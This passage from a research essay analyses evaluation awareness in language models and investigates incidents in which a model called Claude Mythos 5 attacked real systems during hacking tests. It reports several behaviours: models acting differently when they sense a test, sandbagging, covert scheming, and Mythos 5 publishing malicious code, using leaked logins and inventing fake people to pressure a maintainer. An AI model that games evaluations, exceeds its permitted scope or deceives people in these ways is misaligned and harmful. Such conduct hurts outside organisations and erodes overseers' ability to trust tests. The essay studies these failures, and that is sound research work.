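Heidari and colleagues next checked whether models mentioned a test more often on prompts that the probes scored as more test-like. They collected 3,000 answers per model to MASK questions, and another model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness of a test) to 3 (changing the answer because of that awareness). In every model, at least 93.9 percent of the answers scored 0. The correlation between these scores and the probe's scores did not exceed 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models random directions correlated at least as strongly.

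The correlation could never have been large, because so few answers mentioned a test. If a share p of the answers has a nonzero score, even a probe that ranked all of those above the rest would reach a correlation of only about

√(3p(1 − p)),

which is 0.38 when p is 5 percent. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence of a gap between representing a test and mentioning it than they seem. The comparison with random directions is more telling, since it shows that the probes had little or no power to predict what a model would say.

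Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side of the direction raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and strong steering sometimes made the model return nothing.

This experiment intervenes on the link between the state and the words, but it has the usual weaknesses of steering. At the strongest settings, the added vector was about as long as the model's average activation, which probably pushed activations far outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. The prompts that define the direction also mention evaluators, so adding it may just make the model more likely to talk about evaluation. Heidari and colleagues compared the steered answers with unsteered ones, not with answers steered along random directions. They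 also scored only remarks about testing, so they did not test the link between the state and the rest of the model's behavior.

### From the internal state to the behavior

Nguyen and colleagues had tried to change behavior a year earlier. They told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. They then tried to undo the effect. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy. Steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered up to 25 percent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 percent, so even the better result is weak evidence about awareness. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent. The model was underperforming because the researchers had told it to, not because it had recognized a test, so suppressing a belief about tests might have done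 little even if the probes had found one.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) examines a better case. As Devbunova describes the work, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model organism to behave differently under evaluation, and found that removing a direction in its activations suppressed that behavior. This intervention supports the link from the model's internal state to its behavior, and the behavior's origin is known because the researchers trained it in. But gaming that arises by accident might not work through the same kind of direction.

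Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the most informative test on a model without a planted fault. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant has leaked company techniques to students and can delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nobody is logging its actions. In more than 80 percent of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested, and it misbehaved in none.

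They then suppressed 14 directions that might represent or support awareness of a test, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. Suppressing any of them made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of the scenarios. In the scenario with the leaked techniques, the unsteered model refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Awareness of a test may therefore have affected the model's behavior even when it didn't mention one.

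Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehavior in about 1,000 runs, so a rate of 8 percent is unlikely to come from disturbing the network in general. This is a better control for the sparse autoencoder features than for the four contrast directions, because Anthropic matched the random features in strength to the sparse autoencoder features and scaled the contrast directions separately.

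The effect also varied with the type of test. Suppression raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but left it at zero in scenarios about financial crime. On the first 100 scenarios, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 percent of the time without steering, so the most effective suppression removed most of the newer model's advantage. Most of the directions removed less than half of it or none. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, which in some cases made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4.

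Suppressing a feature can show what changes without it, but not how much the feature normally affects behavior. Anthropic checked this on the earlier snapshot and found that, among runs that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. Those four features therefore explain little of why the model misbehaved in some runs and not in others.

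### Whether writing it down matters

When suppressing the state reduces both good behavior and remarks about testing, the state may affect behavior directly, or it may do so by leading the model to write that it is in a test. Editing the chain of thought helps distinguish these possibilities.

OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the reasoning of models that could take covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about evaluation from the reasoning, and less common when they added them. This experiment intervenes on the link from words to behavior. It needs the control described earlier, a neutral edit of similar length.

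The finding complicates the project's main result. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming. In tests that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the training also made the models more aware of being tested, which may account for some of the improvement. On conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, the rate of deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. We would expect a smaller improvement there if awareness explained part of the gain in tests, but OpenAI measured deception differently in the two settings and warns against comparing them directly. The announcement doesn't report how large the effect of editing the reasoning was, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain to discount.

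### What else a "test" direction may carry

Anthropic suppressed several directions in Sonnet 4.5, including ones named "fake or suspicious content", "fantasy / fiction" and "living in a simulation or dream". One of the contrasts was between "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario". None of these concepts is the same as being tested. For example, a model may read a suspicious phishing email or help a user write a novel when no one is testing it.

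The difference matters because a suppressed model is meant to show what the normal model would do in ordinary use. If suppression makes the model less suspicious in general, it may comply with requests that the normal model would refuse whether or not it was being tested. This is consistent with Anthropic's longer automated audits, in which suppressing either the direction for suspicious content or the one for fiction increased several kinds of bad behavior, mostly by making the model comply with harmful instructions rather than pursue bad goals of its own.

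Anthropic has repeated the suppression on later models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, in which suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Lower suspicion would produce this pattern, but so would a model that guards against misuse more carefully when it expects a test.

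Anthropic considered a related possibility, that its directions mix awareness of tests with ethical behavior. It thinks this is less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct. It also points out that the results don't require strategic deception. Noticing a test might remind the model of its principles, and the model would then behave worse without that reminder.

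*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that different signs of an evaluation can have opposite effects. The researchers gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18 percent of the plain requests, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical, which suggests a test just as mentioning a grader does, raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

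A direction that mixes the two could therefore push behavior either way. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards "evaluation", harmful requests succeeded 7.5 points more often, and steering towards "deployment" had the opposite effect. Random directions had no effect. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, steering away from "evaluation" made behavior worse. The two models may respond to tests differently, or the directions may represent different things. Devbunova's first probe, also in Llama-3.1-8B, followed the format of the prompt.

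An investigator could separate these meanings with prompts that combine them differently. For example, a company might grade an agent on requests from real customers. This would be a test, but neither fictional nor suspicious. A direction that represents tests should be active on those requests and inactive on the novel and the phishing email. Suppressing it should change behavior only on the graded requests. Nobody has reported this check for the directions in Sonnet 4.5.

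### When the awareness arises

Heidari and colleagues repeated their measurements on four checkpoints of each OLMo 3 model: pretrained, fine-tuned, preference-tuned and the final reasoning model. The probes already separated test prompts from ordinary ones in the pretrained models, and did so better after fine-tuning. The direction also changed during fine-tuning. Its cosine similarity with the pretrained version was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, but the directions in the three later checkpoints were nearly identical, with similarities of at least 0.998.

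Remarks about testing followed a similar pattern. During fine-tuning, the share of answers with some sign of awareness of being tested rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent in the smaller model and from 0.9 to 3.4 percent in the larger one, which reached 6.1 percent by the end of training. Format may explain part of the increase, because the pretrained models answered directly, without a separate reasoning section where they could comment on the question. The effect of steering grew with each stage in the smaller model but was strongest before fine-tuning in the larger one.

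Nayan and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions helps it recognize tests. Within a model family, this training raised the chance that a model would rank a test transcript above an ordinary one by 5 to 17 percentage points, a larger gain than they found from a tenfold increase in size. OpenAI saw awareness of being tested rise during ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities as well as during its training against scheming. In Sonnet 4.5, features such as the one for suspicious content became more active on tempting scenarios during training, while misbehavior became rarer.

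These comparisons show only when awareness increased. Finding the cause would require retraining experiments like those Blank and colleagues ran for sycophancy. The grader gap measured in o3 is closer to causal evidence about motive, because the researchers changed what the model believed about graders. But it doesn't identify the internal state involved or show what in training produced it.

### Following one model from training to behavior

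No study has yet traced, in one model, how something in training produced an internal state that then caused a change in behavior the researchers didn't plant. OLMo 3 would suit such a study because its data and checkpoints are public.

The researchers would first need a direct measure of gaming. They could write each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, with the same opportunity to cheat, and calculate

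gaming gap = (cheating rate in ordinary-looking tasks) − (cheating rate in test-looking tasks).

They would then train several copies of one checkpoint with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. In one group, the graders would penalize cheating only when a task looked like a test. In the other, they would penalize the same total number of cheating attempts, whether or not the task looked like a test. If uneven penalties cause gaming, the gap should grow in the first group and stay small in the second.

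Next they would look for the internal state that connects the cue to the behavior, using prompts that distinguish being tested from reading fiction or being suspicious. They would suppress this state in tasks that look like tests, keeping its strength within the range seen in ordinary-looking tasks, and copy it from test-looking tasks into ordinary-looking ones. As controls, they would repeat both interventions with random directions of equal strength. They would then run everything again with remarks about testing edited out of the reasoning, to see how much of the effect depends on the model writing them down.

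Suppose the gap is 3 points in the evenly penalized group and 21 in the unevenly penalized group, so the uneven penalties added 18. If suppressing the state reduces the larger gap to 8 points and doesn't change the smaller one, then 13 of the 18 points depend on that state, and the other 5 need another explanation. The researchers should also use the account to predict the gap on new kinds of task before running those tasks.

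The researchers would still have planted the cause by making the penalties uneven, even though nobody had shown the model how to game a test. The second half of the study would start from an ordinary training run in which gaming had appeared unintentionally. The researchers would check that run's graders for the same unevenness, correct any they found, and train again. If the gap remained, they would have explained how gaming can arise but not how it arose in that model.

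The hardest part may be writing tasks that the model takes for ordinary work. AISI's results suggest that an opportunity to misbehave can look like a test, however realistic the environment is. A model that suspected both versions of a task were tests would behave well in both, and the measured gap in its behavior would be smaller than the real one.

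## Why Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test

While Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos 5, the model broke into a real company's database. Nobody had planted this failure, so investigators had to work backwards from the transcript to find the cause.

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside machines installed it. The machines probably belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One machine leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter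 a firm's live database. In its chain of thought, the model generally called the internet a simulation.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, covered this incident and two others, which involved Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this claim as too strong because it had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed".

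The July explanation is correct only if the model held the belief and attacked because of it. A chain of thought that mentions a simulation is some evidence that the model held the belief, but it hardly shows that the belief caused the attack.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system. It showed each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1 percent that way. It had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27 percent.

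The comparison is a little unfair to the model. Anthropic asked the copies directly, and they had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. That prompt gave Mythos 5 a good reason to start out doubtful, but not to stay doubtful for almost 1,900 actions. A reasoner who weighs evidence properly updates by

new odds = old odds × (probability of the output if real / probability of the output if simulated).

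Suppose she starts with a 1 percent probability that the internet is real, and each output is twice as likely to appear if the internet is real as if it is simulated. Ten independent outputs multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 91 percent. The actual outputs weren't independent, since a simulation that can fake one website can probably fake others, so her probability should rise more slowly. It should still rise, but Mythos 5 sometimes took convincing detail as a sign of how elaborate the simulation was.

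The timing also counts against the July explanation. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88 percent of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15 percent by about action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. If the model had adopted the plan because it was confident it was in a simulation, that confidence should have been high at the time, but it mostly came later.

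However, these answers are a poor guide to what the model believed. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7 percent did it stop or scale back. Perhaps no single belief produced all these answers, as Lindsey's remark about "split-brained" models would suggest.

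### Whether the belief made a difference

To test whether the belief affected the attack, Anthropic edited the transcript to make the internet look more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns. Adding evidence of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, with or without the evidence.

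This suggests that the belief made no difference, but a stronger edit did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead, so it seems to have taken the line as information about the target and not just as a hint that somebody wanted it to stop.

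Both results make sense if the model continues whenever

P(target is real) × (harm if it is real) < (value of finishing the task).

Suppose the model weighs the harm of attacking a real system twice as heavily as the benefit of finishing the task. It then continues until it thinks the target is more likely real than not. If evidence raises its estimate from 5 to 40 percent, it says something different but still continues, and it stops if it becomes certain. On this reading, the July explanation left out how little weight the model gave to a risk it had noticed, which Anthropic calls recklessness. A more careful model would have stopped at 5 percent. An investigator could look for such a threshold with a series of edits that make the target look increasingly real.

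Anthropic also inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the message came three turns earlier. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues partly because of what it has just been doing. But instructions might also have less effect the further back they are, whatever comes in between. And if the three turns came from the original transcript, the edited version showed the model ignoring the message, which could also have weakened the message's effect. Replays with three harmless turns in between would help distinguish these explanations.

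The other two models responded differently, so giving all three incidents a single explanation would wrongly group different causes together. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and it explicitly described the company's website as real in its reasoning. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often it acted against the site, which was 69 percent of replays without the evidence and 67 percent with it. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was apparently wrong about what it had permission to do.

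The July explanation fits the research model best. This model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point, so the original outcome was partly luck. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model stopped every time. It stopped in 14 percent of replays after a neutral statement and never after a statement that the environment was simulated. In this model, the belief about whether the environment was real did control the behavior, although the model had formed its belief by reading the evidence selectively.

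The research model had also lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, and it had no way to quit. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing the target. The model therefore attacked partly because its task was impossible and it had no permitted way to end it.

### What the internal readings add

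Anthropic also looked for differences between Mythos 5's internal representations and what it wrote. It found 234 actions where the reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, produced descriptions indicating that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations resembled those preceding words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in matched text.

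For the model's answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder sometimes produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". A consistent signal of this kind appeared in 4 percent of the answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated. Anthropic points out that this may be benign, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and the autoencoder may simply have described that text.

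Anthropic treats these results as weak, and Karvonen and colleagues' failure to predict behavior with such tools is another reason to treat them that way. It would help to know how often the autoencoder's output indicates a real environment when the model is in a simulation. Both tools only read the network, so they can't show whether such a representation affected the attack.

### Where the behavior came from

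Anthropic mainly attributes Mythos 5's mistaken conclusion to biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. To find the origin of this bias, Anthropic searched reinforcement learning records for milder cases. An automated classifier flagged 3.4 percent of episodes early in Mythos 5's training, 1.7 percent midway and 2.0 percent late. In the most common kind of case, the model argued that it could break an instruction because the tests wouldn't check.

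The model also used the excuse from the incident, that nothing was real, mostly in tasks with mock websites and applications. The share of episodes in these tasks in which it justified reckless or dishonest acts this way fell from about 0.65 to 0.14 percent over training.

Anthropic concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to reward biased reasoning directly. The falling rates support this, but the average could fall even if training rewarded biased reasoning on a few tasks. Some of the mock websites were broken, which made the intended solution unavailable, and the model invented data or guessed passwords instead. If such attempts sometimes succeeded, training could have favored biased reasoning on impossible tasks while discouraging it elsewhere. An investigator could check this by comparing the rewards for answers with and without biased reasoning on the same task.

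Anthropic also suggests that training in so many simulations may have taught its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption was usually correct during training, so the models could have learned it from the training data without anyone rewarding bias.

The best evidence about the failure's origins comes from a training experiment. Anthropic has some training tasks meant to teach a model its limits. For example, some are impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It later compared the released model with another branch that started from the same checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning but received more of this training. A grader model scored biased reasoning in simulated tests from 1 to 10, where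 lower is better.

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |
| Branch with more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

The extra tasks probably helped, but the two branches may have differed in other ways too. The released model had also trained with a new penalty for asking users unnecessary questions, which might make a model more likely to continue when it is unsure. Unless the other branch had the same penalty, it could explain part of the difference. The branch with more alignment tasks may also have become better at recognizing alignment tests, as OpenAI's models did when OpenAI trained them against scheming.

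The shared checkpoint already scored 5.2, so the bias arose before it. The absence of the extra tasks therefore didn't cause the bias, even if those tasks account for the whole difference. Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

It did find that training can produce a related failure. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, then tested it in a simulation based on a separate incident involving OpenAI's models. That version attacked an outside company in 38 percent of runs. Mythos 5 never did so in the same simulation, so this result doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked real systems in its own test.

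### A second incident, in Britain

In July 2026, Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately allowed several models internet access. In 10 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

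Some prompts wrongly led the model to think that no permitted solution existed. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so an apparently impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs affected real people or organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

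AISI's replays, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, make belief in a simulation look even less important. When a task runs too long, the system replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers added facts to this summary showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the number of runs in which it continued to 3 of 25.

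In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a single clear line always stopped the original plan. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the latest output and AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. The effect of Anthropic's message about scope weakened within three turns. AISI also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

AISI then asked the model whether the maintainer was real and classified the bad arguments in its answers. The most common, in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. In 12 percent, the model cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. All of the bad arguments were for the maintainer being simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude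 models did. The AISI researchers infer that it engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably to complete its task.

The arguments all pointed one way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model's reasoning served its task. The maintainer was real, so the good evidence pointed towards "real", and we would expect most bad arguments to conclude the opposite. A model that had merely learned to assume simulations would make the same mistakes. An investigator could test the two explanations with a task that the model can complete only if a website is real, such as buying a ticket to a live event. If its reasoning serves the task, it should make bad arguments that the website is real. If it just assumes simulations, it should still call the website fake.

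AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models do better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic credits better training, but AISI's researchers say the newer models may instead have recognized an alignment test. The possibility of a test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, and much more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning. Evaluation gaming may therefore account for some of the apparent improvement.

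These explanations come from Anthropic, which made the model, and AISI, which ran one of the tests, and the two shared findings while they worked. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on either yet. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August.

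### Whether "biased reasoning" explains the attack

On the checklist used for sycophancy, the explanation of Mythos 5's attacks does well only in describing what happened.

| Item | Grade | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Good | Rates from settings that the model takes to be real |
| Trigger | Fair | Replays that separately vary whether the task is possible and whether the model can quit |
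| Parts | Poor | Changing internal states during a replay |
| Organization | Poor | Showing how recent actions come to outweigh an instruction |
| Origin in data | Poor | Retraining with fewer simulated websites |
| Role of reward | Fair | Several training branches that differ in only one respect |
| Predictions that held | Fair | Predicting the effects of new edits before running them |
| Rivals excluded | Fair | The ticket experiment |

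Saying that Mythos 5 concluded the internet was simulated because of "biased reasoning" mostly redescribes the behavior, much as saying that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue" does. But it adds the testable claim that the errors favored continuing the task.

Biased reasoning could have caused a model to attack if its mistaken conclusion led to the attack. This is plausible for the research model, which stopped whenever Anthropic made its reasoning start from the truth. It is less plausible for Mythos 5, which often continued after admitting that the target might be real. Mythos 5 may have used biased reasoning to excuse a plan it would have followed anyway.

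Biased reasoning also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other Claude models. Anthropic ran a simulated version of the exercise 150 times and recorded how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. These rates don't rise and fall with the models' scores for biased reasoning.

| Model | Mean biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful action |
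|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.6 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4.1 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% |

Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but did severe harm 22 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Older models may have been just as willing to do harm but less able. AISI found that when Opus 4.8 held back from an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles. The bias scores come from different scenarios than the harm rates, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so small differences mean little. But the gap in harm rates is large, and the bias scores don't explain it.

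The momentum effect is closer to a mechanism because it involves a specific cause, the model's own recent actions, and implies that an instruction should weaken as those actions accumulate. AISI found one way this could happen. In the original run, the summary that replaced the transcript used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The model may later read a mistaken conclusion in the summary as an established fact. This can't be the whole mechanism, because AISI's researchers removed such words before their replays and Mythos 5 still attacked. An investigator could look for the rest by patching activations between a replay in which the model stops after a reminder of scope and one in which it continues. Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads that carry a user's opinion.
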